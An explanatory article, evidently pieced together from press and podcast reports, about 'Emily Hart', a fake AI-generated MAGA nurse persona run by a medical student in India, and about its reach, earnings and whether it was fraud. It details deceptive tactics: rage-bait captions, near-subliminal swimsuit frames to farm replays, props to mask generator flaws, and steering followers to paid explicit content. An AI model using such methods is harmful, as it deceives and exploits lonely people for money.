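# Emily Hart, the AI-generated MAGA influencer run by a medical student in India

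## What happened between January and August 2026

In January 2026, a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who goes by the pseudonym Sam invented Emily Hart, a fictional American nurse, and presented her on Instagram as a real woman. He generated her pictures with AI, gave her pro-Trump MAGA ("Make America Great Again") politics, and sold explicit images of her to subscribers on another site. Instagram banned the account in February. On 21 April, the American technology magazine WIRED revealed that a man in India had been running it. In August, Sam told the story again, at much greater length, on a podcast from KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster.

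Nearly everything known about the affair comes from Sam himself. EJ Dickson, a senior culture writer at WIRED, found him and interviewed him first. Morgan Sung, who hosts the KQED podcast, interviewed him later and had Dickson on as a guest. The news sites that covered the story in between mostly retold Dickson's article. Agreement among the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since they usually rely on the same anonymous man. Outsiders could check only the public posts and the later disappearance of the pages.

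### Sam and his reasons

KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* gives the fullest portrait of Sam. He is in the last year of a five-and-a-half-year medical course, is studying for the entrance exam to a specialist programme, and wants to be an orthopaedic surgeon. He lives with his parents, grandparents, aunt and uncle. He asked Sung to withhold his name because publicity could end his medical career and his chance to emigrate. He had given WIRED the same reason, according to Mediaite's *Indian Man Made Enough Money for Med School After Tricking 'Dumb' Republicans*.

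His wish to leave India has a lot to do with caste. The Indian government reserves a share of public jobs and university places for members of lower castes, to make up for generations of discrimination. Sam's family is from the middle of the caste hierarchy and has long been middle-class but could never afford private education, so he had to compete for one of the limited places at a public university. He told Sung that reservation started as a good idea but leaves families like his with no way up. Medicine was never his great ambition, but it pays better than most work in India, and doctors are in demand abroad.

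He had the United States in mind, which he knew from *Friends*, *How I Met Your Mother* and the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. When he learned that Sung lived in Los Angeles, he asked whether the city was really like the game. He also followed American politics closely enough that he and his friends used to joke about Trump's supporters. Dickson thinks only someone with a real interest in American culture could have pulled this off.

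Reports differ on how badly he needed money. We Got This Covered's *Emily Hart had millions of MAGA fans drooling over her content* reports that he was struggling to pay for his medical licensing exams, and The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes 'Dumb' MAGA Men With AI Model* describes him as cash-strapped. He told KQED that his parents were helping with tuition and exam fees, and that he wanted money of his own for travel, protein powder and an eventual move to America. The two versions could both be true of a student with no income, but the KQED account is more specific and less flattering to him, which is some reason to prefer it.

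Ordinary student work held little appeal for Sam, who estimated that it paid about a dollar an hour, or roughly $100 a month for four hours a day. He was already busy with classes, a medical internship and revision. He tried online fitness coaching and drop shipping, in which a seller takes orders for goods that a supplier sends directly to the buyer. He also tutored students for the American medical licensing exam and sold them study notes. After seeing advertisements about making money from AI clips, he made AI videos based on the game Roblox for YouTube. The American Bazaar reports that neither the videos nor the notes earned him anything meaningful.

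### The invention of Emily Hart

Then, scrolling through Instagram, he came across a blonde woman in military dress who posted pictures of herself with Donald Trump. He could tell she was AI-generated, but she had an enormous following.

Hart was an AI influencer, a social media personality whose face, body and often words come from AI, whether or not the person running the account admits it. Such accounts were already common. Dickson told KQED that she began noticing them after Trump's 2024 election win, in videos of young blonde women kneading dough or sweeping rustic kitchens. The videos imitated the "tradwife" genre, in which influencers celebrate traditional homemaking, but the women wore much lower-cut dresses and did not look quite real. Dickson searched for more and found many AI-generated MAGA women.

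People had played similar tricks without AI. In a March article about Jessica Foster, another fake "MAGA dream girl", the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in 2023 someone used a real Trump supporter's photographs to run a left-wing account meant to provoke, and that in 2024 others made European influencers appear to be devoted Trump voters. Those schemes relied on pictures of real women, who could find out and object. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the newspaper that AI has helped such accounts multiply because they are easy to create, can be altered endlessly and give their makers a clear way to make money.

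Sam first tried to copy the military woman for an Indian audience. This failed, he says, because the image generator could not produce an Indian woman who looked real, and because Indian men do not spend money online the way American men do. So he targeted Americans instead. He used Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, for the pictures and took advice on the character from Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which also supplied the name.

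The character, Emily Hart, was a nurse in her early twenties from Buffalo, in upstate New York, who lived in New York City. (Dickson gives her age as both 23 and 24 in the KQED episode.) In one video she has just come home to a tiny apartment after a 12-hour shift at Bellevue, a large public hospital in Manhattan. She drove a pickup truck. She went ice fishing, drank light beer and fired guns at a shooting range, often in a red MAGA cap and sometimes in an American flag bikini. According to The Daily Beast, Sam was inspired by the actresses Jennifer Lawrence and Sydney Sweeney, and he also gave Emily a love of the Bible.

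Sam chose Hart's opinions as carefully as her hobbies. He wrote captions opposing abortion and gun control and supporting the deportation of illegal immigrants, and Dickson recalls racist and transphobic memes among the posts. Sam told KQED that he believed none of it.

Parts of Emily Hart's biography were implausible, such as ice fishing in a bikini. Dickson noticed a subtler problem, which was that such an outspoken conservative had supposedly chosen to study and then settle in New York City. She conceded to Sung that such people exist, but she doubted that they looked like Hart.

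### From the first posts to the ban

Sam began posting as Emily Hart in January. The early posts were generic, and accounts differ on why they became political. According to The American Bazaar's summary of the WIRED interview, pictures of an attractive woman drew little interest until Gemini suggested a narrower audience. Sam told KQED that the first few private messages already came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies. Both may have happened within a few days of each other. The order affects somewhat how much of the idea can be attributed to Gemini, but Sam's memory is the only evidence for it.

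The account could grow so fast because of how Instagram chooses what to show. Users see posts from accounts they don't follow as well as ones they do. Ranking software estimates which posts will hold each user's attention, based on whether earlier viewers watched to the end, replayed, commented or shared. A short video, or reel, that does well with a few hundred people can go out to many thousands who have never heard of the account. This rewards engagement bait, which is content designed to prompt those reactions so that it spreads further. Rage bait is engagement bait that works through anger, and it can benefit from opponents too, because their angry comments also count as engagement. Sam made both rage bait and other engagement bait. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that politics also makes such images more likely to appear in people's feeds.

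Sam did not earn money directly from attention on Instagram. The site is strict about nudity, so people who sell sexual content tend to use it to attract followers and then send them to sites where customers subscribe, tip and buy individual pictures or messages. OnlyFans, the best known of these, lets creators use AI to edit pictures and manage messages but bans wholly synthetic characters, so Sam used Fanvue, a competitor that allows them. Gemini blocks explicit images, so he made those with Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Instagram account had no label disclosing the use of AI, but Sam says he did tell the people who paid him on Fanvue.

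He estimates that the account took three weeks to gain its first 1,000 followers and one more week to reach 14,000 or 15,000. If he started in January and Instagram banned him in February, the account lasted between four and a little over eight weeks, and had few followers for the first three. Headlines about a "top" MAGA influencer are misleading for an account that lasted such a short time.

Sam enjoyed it at first. He disliked the politics of the men he was fooling and found it funny that they did not know who was answering them. Soon he was getting a hundred or more Instagram messages a day, many of them crude, along with unsolicited sexual pictures and videos. He stopped reading the Instagram messages, but those on Fanvue were harder to ignore because the people there were paying. He told Sung that he had never understood how much attention women get online, or how unpleasant most of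 it is.

He was also troubled by messages from men who wrote to Emily Hart about loneliness, failed marriages and the deaths of parents. Dickson believes that the student had been comfortable taking money from an imagined crowd of foolish Trump supporters, but much less so once they became individuals with problems, and that he quickly felt guilty and burned out. In the spring, however, We Got This Covered reported that he had no regrets. He may have changed his mind between the two interviews, or he may have chosen his words more carefully the second time because he was anonymous and had a career to protect.

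In February, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, took down Emily Hart's Instagram account for "fraudulent" activity but left her Facebook page up. According to Sung, the accusations that Sam was a scammer came after the ban, and by then he was already sick of the work.

### The exposure in April

The account had been gone for about two months when WIRED published Dickson's article about it on Tuesday 21 April. The headline was "This Scammer Used an AI-Generated MAGA Girl to Grift 'Super Dumb' Men", and the insult was Sam's own. Dickson posted some of Sam's remarks on X the same day, and The Daily Dot reproduced them in a report that also dates Meta's takedown to February. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) also gives 21 April as the date of the WIRED report, as does an entry in the AI incidents database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation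 and Development, OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026). AI wrote the OECD entry's summary, so it is weak independent evidence.

The Facebook page disappeared around this time. International Business Times UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* reports that it was removed after the Instagram account, and The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026) reports that both pages appeared to be down by 23 April.

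The story spread quickly to India and Ukraine through NDTV's *Indian Student Created MAGA "Influencer" With AI, Made Thousands Of Dollars* and dev.ua's *MAGA supporters are stupid people*, both based on the WIRED report. Six weeks later, on 2 June, Laci Mosley devoted an episode of her humorous podcast about scams to it, *The Fake MAGA Influencer w/ Sydnee Washington & Marie Faustin* (Team Coco, 2026).

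### The second round in August

KQED released its two-part series on 12 and 19 August. The first part contains most of what the public knows about Sam's family, motives and change of heart. According to the episode list of KQED's *Close All Tabs*, the second covers Emily Hart's downfall, the spread of similar schemes and Sam's argument that nobody should call him a scammer.

Sung had also promised listeners that the second part would cover what became of the student's dream of moving to America. KQED's further reading for that part gives an idea of the obstacles, with articles on delays in an American visa programme that threaten the placement of hundreds of doctors, visa trouble among foreign medical residents whom American hospitals need, and Indians leaving Britain as it tightens its own rules.

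In the first part, Sam still calls himself a final-year student, and neither he nor Sung mentions a lawsuit, a criminal charge or any action by his university. That may be partly because he is anonymous. WIRED and KQED both withheld his name, and it would be hard for his university to discipline him or for a subscriber to sue him without knowing who he is.

International Business Times UK's *MAGA's Ultimate 'Anti-Woke' Cheat Code Exposed After Thirsting Over AI Blonde* (2026) is dated 14 August, two days after the first KQED episode. It is probably the source of the mistaken idea that the exposure happened in August, because readers new to Emily Hart would reasonably take an August article with "exposed" in the headline for fresh news. The same outlet had already covered the WIRED revelations.

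### How people reacted

Much of the press treated the affair as a joke on Trump's supporters. Headlines in WIRED, The Daily Beast, Mediaite and The Independent all quoted Sam's word "dumb". Few of the men who followed or paid Emily Hart have spoken publicly. Accounts of what they thought come from Sam, who had an interest in finding them ridiculous, and from Dickson, who suggested on KQED that they were drawn partly to a beautiful woman who agreed with all their opinions.

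Conservative outlets treated the story more seriously. The Daily Wire's *Indian Scammer Might Be Behind Your Favorite Hot MAGA Influencer* accused Sam of bragging about "conning" conservative men. Fox News focused more on the technology. The consumer-technology commentator Kurt Knutsson discussed how hard it has become to tell real people from fake ones online in a segment on the network's morning programme, *Fake MAGA influencer exposed as AI persona*. The network also interviewed Emily Austin, a podcast host who works in sports and politics and is the kind of real woman Emily Hart was competing with. In Fox News' *She didn't exist, but the money did*, Austin called the story "frightening", said too few people were aware of the problem, and asked for more transparency about AI.

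Coverage on all sides repeatedly mentioned Sam's nationality. Mediaite's headline began "Indian Man", The Daily Wire's began "Indian Scammer", and We Got This Covered, a pop-culture site, also called him an Indian scammer. This wording fell well short of abuse, but it made his country part of the offence. The most openly hostile recorded comment about India came earlier, from a stranger who still believed Emily Hart was American. Sam told KQED that he had accidentally left the location as New Delhi when he set up her Facebook profile, and that the man noticed and wrote to ask whether she had been to India. Before she could answer, he warned her that it was a bad place, unsafe for women, and that she should not have gone.

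## How the account drew followers and money, and how reliable the figures are

Before the pro-Trump nurse, Sam tried an Indian version of the blonde military woman and gave up on her. He told KQED that her pictures looked fake because image generators are trained mostly on American material. His other reason was that Indian men would not pay. He meant tipping, which he says he has never seen anyone do in India. This sounds more like a hunch than a finding. He gives no views, followers or earnings for the Indian woman, and he may never have posted her pictures.

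His pictures of attractive women with no particular personality also got little attention, ThePrint reports, and Gemini generated a warning that anyone offering a generic model was "competing with a million other models". The warning makes sense because anyone can generate a pretty face for almost no money, so there are so many that people have little reason to follow one rather than another.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies technology and democracy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told WIRED that American women aged 18 to 29 lean so heavily liberal that a pro-Trump woman of that age is rare, which makes her more effective as an online character, according to International Business Times UK. Sam had also seen a similar account succeed. The military woman he copied sounds a lot like Jessica Foster, though he does not name her. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on 20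 March that Foster had gained more than a million followers in four months, so her account would have been about two months old when Sam began.

It is unclear whether the generic pictures appeared on Emily Hart's account or on an earlier one. KQED describes Hart's profile as "pretty generic at first", which suggests the same account changed its content. If so, the change may help explain why the account grew slowly for three weeks and then quickly in the fourth.

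### Hiding the faults in the pictures

According to posts by Dickson that ThePrint summarises, Sam made Hart partly by feeding a picture of the actress Sydney Sweeney into a custom AI tool. The hair and eyes repeatedly came out wrong, so Sam gave her a MAGA cap and sunglasses. She wore the sunglasses while ice fishing, but also inside her home and at night.

These props probably helped with consistency too. An influencer needs many pictures that recognisably show the same person, and a cap and dark glasses leave much less of the face to match. Sung had assumed that the cap was there only to appeal to Trump's supporters, but Sam told her it was "beneficial in both ways". Dickson thinks that MAGA has a much stronger visual style online than progressives do, so a cap and a flag bikini were enough to establish Hart's politics before anyone read a caption.

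KQED plays clips in which Hart talks to the camera by a pool and after a hospital shift, but Sam found video harder to make convincing and mostly used still images. He could publish these as reels by showing a picture for a few seconds with music over it. Some of Hart's reels used John Denver's "Take Me Home, Country Roads".

The work took Sam between 30 minutes and an hour a day. NDTV reports that AI produced the captions as well as the face and body, but Sam says he wrote something himself every day. The captions were so short that writing them himself would have added little work.

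### Getting Instagram to spread the posts

Sam found that more divisive captions got more engagement. One of them read "POV: You were assigned intelligent at birth, but you identify as liberal" (POV means "point of view", a common opening for jokes online). The caption insulted both liberals and transgender people by borrowing the language used about transgender identity. Conservatives who enjoyed it and liberals who were offended by it might both leave comments.

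Offended liberals left comments, according to BroBible's *Female MAGA Influencer Revealed To Be Male Med Student Using AI*, and Sam welcomed them. The Daily Beast reports that he called his rage bait a "win-win situation". Nobody has published a count of the comments or a breakdown of who wrote them, so it is unclear how much of Hart's reach came from people who disliked her. Sam also says that liberals mostly ignored the left-wing woman he generated later.

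His other method relied on curiosity. A couple of years earlier, TikTok users had made a trend of videos in which someone in frumpy clothes is suddenly dressed up when the beat drops. Sam made a version lasting four to six seconds that showed Hart in ordinary clothes, with a picture of her in a swimsuit inserted somewhere in the middle. He says the picture appeared for a millisecond. That cannot be literally true, since a single frame of ordinary video lasts about 30 times that long, but it was too quick to see properly. Viewers tried to pause on it, missed, and played the reel again, up to six times by Sam's account. He believed that Instagram treated the repeated plays as a sign of an unusually good video and showed it to more people.

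Sam told KQED that his posts normally got 200 or 300 views and that these reels got between 10,000 and 50,000. Some of that jump comes from how Instagram counts views. Martechvibe's *Instagram to Use Views as New Primary Metric* reports that a reel's views include every time it starts to play or replay. Meta's developer documentation separately lists reach, the number of different accounts that have seen the reel at least once. He has never given a figure for reach.

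If everyone who saw a swimsuit reel played it five times, 10,000 to 50,000 views would mean roughly 2,000 to 10,000 people. That is still between 7 and 50 times the audience of an ordinary post, so if Sam remembers the numbers correctly, Instagram was showing these reels to more people. It is less certain that the replays were the reason, because the swimsuit and the familiar format could also have helped. Sam does not mention trying a reel with the swimsuit on screen for the whole six seconds.

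### From free posts to paid ones

By early 2026, it was common for Instagram accounts to steer followers to paid sites. Indicator's *Instagram's AI thirst traps are speedrunning deception* describes ten accounts, with nearly 3 million followers between them, that all worked the same way. Each used an attractive AI-generated woman to draw people in and fake photographs of her with celebrities to increase engagement, then steered followers to an adult profile on Fanvue. One of the ten was Jessica Foster, and two others were policewomen. Sam relied mainly on partisan captions and swimsuit reels instead of celebrity photographs, but also steered followers to an adult profile on Fanvue.

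Sam's Fanvue page took little work to set up. He generated a small number of explicit images, set a subscription fee and put the most explicit material behind a paywall. According to Fanvue's *Creator Earnings & Payouts* (2025), creators can also earn from tips, paid messages, bundles and custom content. The tips astonished Sam. People sent $10 or $20 on top of what they had already paid, sometimes just to get a reply, and one man sent $50. Some of Hart's admirers were not American, including one Sam remembers from Germany and another from Switzerland.

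Many of the replies were automated. Fanvue has a feature that writes messages for creators, drawing on earlier chats. In *How an AI Message Responder Helps Creators Build Stronger Fan Relationships*, Fanvue promises that the software copies a creator's favourite words, emojis and sign-offs, and remembers what a fan said last week. It answers simple questions, such as what something costs, and passes sensitive messages to the creator. Sam was posing as a nurse from Buffalo, so the software imitated that persona.

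KQED reports that he still had to read what subscribers sent, despite the automation. If the feature worked for him as advertised, it may have made his job more upsetting, because it would have left him the conversations about loneliness and dead parents.

He also sold MAGA-themed clothing. One T-shirt read "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats", according to ThePrint. No report gives a price, a supplier or a number sold. Sam and Sung discuss his income at some length in the first KQED episode but never mention the shirts. They were probably a sideline, though he may not have thought to mention them.

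Sam's operation was small even for this business. Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies, notes that one person can run several AI personas on Fanvue at once and earn subscriptions from each, but Sam had only one successful persona.

### What people other than Sam have seen

Some of the story does not depend on his word. He gave WIRED a transcript of his conversation with Gemini, which the magazine reviewed, according to The Independent. Google had good reason to dispute the transcript if it was forged, but did not. Its spokesperson said that in the examples WIRED provided, someone had asked Gemini how to reach an audience with particular political beliefs and it had answered accordingly. Google's defence of the answer suggests that the conversation took place.

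WIRED and the New York Post also reviewed some of Hart's posts themselves, and her Facebook page was still online when the WIRED article came out. Sam later gave KQED the clips of Hart that it plays in the episode. Together with the transcript, this is decent evidence that the Emily Hart account existed and that Sam ran it.

Neither the KQED episode nor any of the articles retelling WIRED's report mentions a bank statement, a Fanvue payment record or a screenshot of Instagram's statistics. WIRED may have asked for some of these and been satisfied, but none of the outlets that repeated its figures say so. Fanvue would have exact earnings and Meta would have exact view counts, but none of this coverage quotes either company on the numbers.

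### How many followers

WIRED reported that Hart had more than 10,000 Instagram followers within a month. This is the best-supported figure for the account, though other outlets have confused its source. The Daily Beast attributes it to Sam. NDTV prints WIRED's whole sentence as a quotation from him, including a description of Hart's pictures as "softcore AI-generated content". Sam doesn't describe his work that way anywhere else, and the sentence reads much more like Dickson's own writing.

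Dickson could also have read the follower count herself, since it is public. KQED says she began investigating Hart at the beginning of the year, when the account may still have been live, and she remembers details from the profile, such as where Hart had gone to college. The retellings don't show whether she checked the count or took the number from Sam.

Sam says the account had 1,000 followers after three weeks and 14,000 or 15,000 a week later. His figures are more detailed than WIRED's and a little higher, but consistent with them. If he were inventing a success story, he would probably have left out the three slow weeks. However, nobody else has confirmed the few thousand followers he claims beyond WIRED's figure.

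ThePrint quotes a sceptic on X who gave a much lower number. He wrote that the account had 3,800 followers and that its posts barely got a few hundred likes, and he mocked the idea that anyone could have earned thousands of dollars from it. But he was reacting to the WIRED article, and Instagram had removed the account two months before. He was probably looking at the Facebook page, which was still up. If so, his figure may well be accurate for the Facebook audience, but it doesn't measure the Instagram one.

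At the other extreme, some outlets reported that Hart had millions of followers. BroBible does so in its first sentence, but later puts the number at over 10,000 and once calls her "Emily Hunt". Asia Business Daily's *'MAGA Influencer' Emily Hart* also reports millions, and it describes Sam as a resident physician and Trump as a former president, neither of which was true in April 2026. The We Got This Covered headline refers to "millions of MAGA fans drooling".

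The mistake has two likely sources. Sam claimed millions of views, which a hurried writer could easily have reported as followers. Jessica Foster, who did have over a million followers, appears alongside Hart in several of the articles, including those in the Latin Times and International Business Times UK. Nobody who dealt with Sam directly has reported more than about 15,000 followers for Hart.

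### How many views

Sam's claims about views are inconsistent. He told WIRED, "Every Reel I posted was getting 3 million views, 5 million views," and in fuller versions of the quotation he goes on to 10 million. In the KQED episode, he says he had about 20 million views by the time he reached 14,000 or 15,000 followers.

Twenty million views is equal to four reels with 5 million views each, fewer than seven with 3 million each, or two with 10 million each. Sam says he wrote something every day, and the account lasted at least four weeks. If he published one reel a day and each got 3 million views, the total would have been at least 84 million.

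The swimsuit reels make "every" even harder to believe. Sam presents them as a breakthrough, but they got 50,000 views at most, and it would take 400 reels of that size to reach 20 million. He says his ordinary posts got a few hundred. The simplest explanation is that a handful of reels did extremely well, the rest did not, and he described the best ones to WIRED as if they were typical.

He may also have been thinking only of his last good week, since he mentions the 20 million views in a sentence about the single week when his following jumped from 1,000 to around 15,000. Seven daily reels with a little under 3 million views each would total about 20 million. But a reel with 10 million views hardly fits that total, since the other six would then average fewer than 2 million each.

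Even the figure of 20 million views warrants some caution, because it implies roughly one new follower for every 1,300 views, a low rate for a character designed to attract followers. The figure could still be right, since it includes replays and many viewers may have been liberals who had no intention of following her. A screenshot of the account's statistics would have shown both views and reach, but Instagram removed the account in February, and Sam may no longer be able to get one.

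### How much money

Sam's income is usually given as "a few thousand dollars", but accounts differ on the period this covers. Sam told WIRED that he made a few thousand dollars a month. In an X post reproduced by The Daily Dot, Dickson wrote on the day the article came out that Sam had not made an insane amount, "just a few grand", by which she seems to mean in total. Sung says in the KQED episode that he made a few thousand dollars within days of starting the account.

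These figures may be compatible because the business seems to have been short-lived. The Instagram account lasted two months at most, though International Business Times UK says Hart posted "for months", which could lead readers to overestimate the total income. Sam appears to have earned nothing at first, since both BroBible and The Daily Beast report that he opened the Fanvue page after gaining his 10,000 followers. That would leave about a month, possibly much less, before Instagram banned him. If the business lasted only a month, its monthly and total income would be the same. Sung could also be right if new subscribers rushed in at the start.

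The most reasonable estimate of Sam's total earnings is therefore a few thousand dollars. He may have earned somewhat more after the ban, because Fanvue can keep charging a page's existing subscribers and Hart's Facebook page was still online and could attract new ones. He has not said when he closed the Fanvue page.

Some outlets overstated how much of Sam's medical training the account paid for. Mediaite reported that the money put him through medical school, but he was already near the end of his course when he invented Hart, and his parents were helping with the fees, so the account cannot have paid for much of it. The Daily Dot also reported that he spent all of the proceeds on medical school bills, but he gave KQED a different reason for wanting the money.

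It is also unclear whether "a few thousand" means what subscribers paid or what Sam received. Under its 2025 policy, Fanvue gives creators 85 per cent of the gross for the first 30 days after they pass an identity check and 80 per cent after that. It normally holds each payment for seven days, and sometimes for as long as 28, before the creator can withdraw it, so any money Sam made "within days" was at first only an account balance. If a customer gets a refund or disputes the charge with a bank, Fanvue can deduct the money from the creator's balance. Nobody has reported whether any of Hart's subscribers got refunds or disputed charges after learning who had been answering them.

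Even a modest total was a lot of money for the hours involved. Suppose Sam received $3,000 in a month and worked 30 to 50 minutes a day, as he told WIRED he did. Over 30 days that is 15 to 25 hours, or between $120 and $200 an hour. At the $1 an hour he expected from student work, or about $100 a month, he would have needed two and a half years to earn as much. The hourly rate is somewhat too high because it leaves out the three weeks when he had almost no audience, and perhaps also the time he spent reading messages. Adding three unpaid weeks at the same pace would lower it to between about $70 and $120. Even the lower rate helps explain why he told WIRED that he was "basically doing nothing" and that the account was "flooded with money".

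The same $3,000 gives an idea of how many people must have paid. At Fanvue's introductory rate of 85 per cent, Sam's customers would have had to spend about $3,530. No report gives the price of Hart's subscription. Fanvue's *Creator Settings* page sets a minimum of $3.99 a month and a maximum of $100, and recommends between $10 and $30. If all of the money had come from subscriptions, the numbers would look like this:

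| Monthly price | Subscribers needed | Share of 15,000 followers | Share of 10,000 followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.99 | 885 | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| $10 | 353 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| $20 | 177 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| $30 | 118 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Sam would have needed fewer subscribers if some of the money came from tips. If tips averaging $20 made up half of the spending, about 88 tips would cover that half, and 59 to 177 subscribers at Fanvue's recommended prices would cover the rest. T-shirt sales would reduce the number of subscribers further.

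So his claim is believable, because at most prices only one or two in a hundred followers would have had to pay, and his followers were sending him between 100 and 300 Instagram messages a day. Making the money within days would have been harder. To bring in $3,530 from subscriptions in a single week, at $10 to $30 each, he would have needed 17 to 50 new subscribers every day. That is possible for an account that is going viral, but his claim to have earned the money that quickly is the one that most needs a payment record to support it.

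WIRED's statement that "many" of Hart's followers also subscribed on Fanvue is consistent with all of this if "many" means about a hundred. The Daily Beast wrote that Sam had tricked "scores" of Trump supporters. Whether or not he tricked them, "scores" is probably a better estimate of how many people paid than any number in the thousands.

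## The view that followers were defrauded, and the reply that they bought a fantasy

Probably about a hundred people paid Sam. They knew Emily Hart from Instagram as a nurse in New York, but she did not exist, and the account had no AI label. Many people would call that a clear scam. Sam denies it, saying he told his paying customers that Hart was artificial and they kept paying.

### Why it looks like fraud

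In one video that KQED plays, Hart calls the viewer "handsome" and says that after a long shift all she can think about is how much she missed him. Unlike an advertisement with a pretty model, the video encourages a man to believe that a particular woman in New York has him in mind, and some men evidently did believe it, or wanted to. Dickson says people who had bought Hart's videos wrote to her about how their days had gone, how much they hated their wives, and how many years it had been since they shared a bed.

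These messages are the best reason to think that the men lost more than the price of a subscription. Even if a man got his $10 or $20 back, he would still have described his marriage, or sent a sexual video of himself, to a stranger who was posing as a sympathetic woman and privately thought men like him were idiots. Sung suspects that many would be horrified to learn who received the videos.

Sam's own remarks also support the view that followers were defrauded. ThePrint quotes him telling WIRED that Trump's supporters are "super dumb people" and that "they fall for it", which implies that they misunderstood what they were getting. The Daily Wire called him a con artist, and so did BroBible, which mostly covers sport and pop culture and was not defending conservatives.

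The apparent support of Meta and the OECD adds little to the view that followers were defrauded. Meta removed the account for "fraudulent" activity, but it was applying its own rules to an Instagram profile, and a fake profile can break those rules without anyone losing money. The most relevant conversations took place on Fanvue, which Meta does not own.

The OECD incident database goes further and lists economic and psychological harm to consumers. Its explanation is AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns readers not to treat the material as the OECD's official view. The explanation also wrongly cites Meta's removal of the account as confirmation that people were harmed, when the removal shows only that Meta thought the account broke its rules. Neither the entry's summary nor its explanation mentions a subscriber who complained.

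### Why Sam says it was not

"I don't feel like I was scamming people," Sam told WIRED, and he still disputed the word "scammer" in KQED's second episode in August, but his reasons have changed. In April, according to The Daily Wire, he speculated that fans would probably have followed Hart even if they had known she wasn't real, because they might "like the sentiment of it". In August he went further and claimed he had told the people who paid him that she wasn't real.

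Sam told KQED that when someone paid for Hart's Fanvue page, he would disclose that she was artificial so that they knew before spending "too much money". He said he told subscribers again when they sent tips. By his account, two or three replied that they already thought she was AI-generated, but that they loved the reels and would support her because she supported Trump and the Republicans. He said many others felt the same way. WIRED had reported in April that few of the fans cared whether she was real.

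If this is accurate, the subscribers were less like victims than fans of a fictional character. People who pay to watch professional wrestling know the wrestlers have agreed on the result in advance and don't ask for their money back.

Dickson argues that OnlyFans became popular because it sells a feeling of direct contact with the person in the pictures, and that this feeling goes well beyond sex. She thinks this explains why someone would pay for a woman he knew to be invented: many of Hart's customers were willing to suspend their disbelief in exchange for a connection they were "trying to convince themselves that they were getting".

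Politics was part of that connection. Dickson compares Hart with Brandi Love, a real adult performer and vocal Trump supporter who rarely posts about politics. Love's customers are buying sexual content from someone who happens to be conservative, whereas Hart also sold political agreement, which Dickson thinks may have excited her customers more than anything else. If they wanted to feel desired and agreed with, Samoffered them that feeling.

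He could also point out that his industry has worked this way for years. Successful OnlyFans creators receive far more messages than they can answer, and many hire "chatters", who, according to the newsletter Feed Me, are paid to pose as the creator when talking to clients. A subscriber who believes he is flirting with a model may be writing to a shift worker in another country. Chatters are not supposed to tell clients the truth, so Sam may have been unusually honest by comparison.

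This defence works only if customers know about the practice. In an interview with the makers of a six-part podcast about OnlyFans, Feed Me remarks that one of them, Leon, sounded amazed to discover that chatters existed. A retired man who came to Fanvue from an Instagram reel about ice fishing is unlikely to have known more than someone making a series about OnlyFans.

### What the subscribers knew, and when

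Sam says he told people Hart was AI-generated once they had paid, and he also describes telling them after they had tipped. His account doesn't make clear how many payments each person made before learning this. He may have told each subscriber at the start and again with every tip, in which case only the subscription fee came from someone who didn't know. Or he may have told some people only after several payments. No report describes what a visitor to the Fanvue page could see before subscribing. A clear statement there that Hart was AI-generated would help Sam's case more than anything he wrote afterwards, and it is odd that he doesn't mention one if it existed.

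Dickson also says that customers asked Hart "all the time" whether she was real or AI, and then went on talking about their lives. Their repeated questioning suggests that the answer mattered to them, and it fits badly with the idea that Sam had told everyone. Some may have asked before he told them, while others may have missed the message, not believed it, or wanted a different answer.

The few replies that Sam recalls are also a poor sample. A man who felt cheated could cancel his subscription without writing to anyone, and a man who felt ashamed had a strong reason to do so. The people who stayed to chat were those who minded least. A better measure would be how many subscribers left within a day or two of hearing the truth, compared with those who had not yet heard it. Fanvue could use its records to count the departures, but nobody has published the figures. Experiments on how people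 respond to AI labels, covered in a later section, are a better test than Sam's memory.

Sam remembers using the wording "I'm artificially generated," which is true of Hart's face and body but also leaves out a good deal. A follower who read it could easily conclude that he was writing to a chatbot and that nobody would see what he sent, though Sam did see it. Another might assume that a real conservative woman was using AI to improve or replace her pictures. Neither would have learned that his messages were going to a male student in India.

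The supporters who said they didn't care that Hart's pictures were fake help Sam's case less than they first appear to, because they said they would back her for backing Trump. Sam did not back Trump and thought people who did were fools. These men still believed the politics were sincere, and nothing Sam has said suggests that he ever corrected them. They could have enjoyed pro-Trump reels from someone who was only pretending, as people enjoy songs by singers who don't mean the words, but they said they wanted to support a fellow Trump supporter.

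Dickson's argument about intimacy therefore supports both views. It explains why a man might keep paying after learning that the woman was artificial. But it also suggests that he most valued contact with another person, and Sam was lying about who that person was.

### Regret and guilt

WIRED reported that Sam had no regrets. KQED's episode suggests that he did, but mostly through the accounts of the two journalists. Sung says that soon after opening the Fanvue page, Sam "started feeling really bad about it" and disliked deceiving anyone for money. Dickson says, "I think that he felt guilty". When Sam speaks for himself, he describes surprise and disgust at the messages but never says that he is sorry for the men who sent them.

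Dickson conducted the WIRED interview herself, so the conflicting accounts come from the same reporter. She found him thoughtful, and may have noticed discomfort that he was unwilling to put into words. A person can also dislike deceiving people without regretting it, especially if the money was good. If he did feel guilty, though, he must have thought that some of his customers were deceived, because he would have had little to feel bad about if they had all known and been happy with the arrangement.

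### How the law would treat it

No report mentions a case against Sam, so whether he committed fraud can only be judged by applying general rules to his own account. In the United States, the obvious charge would be wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. Prosecutors would have to prove that he made a false statement, that it was material, and that he intended to defraud. The false statement would be easy to prove, since the nurse did not exist. American courts generally don't excuse fraud because the victims were careless or gullible, so Sam's opinion of his customers' intelligence would not help him.

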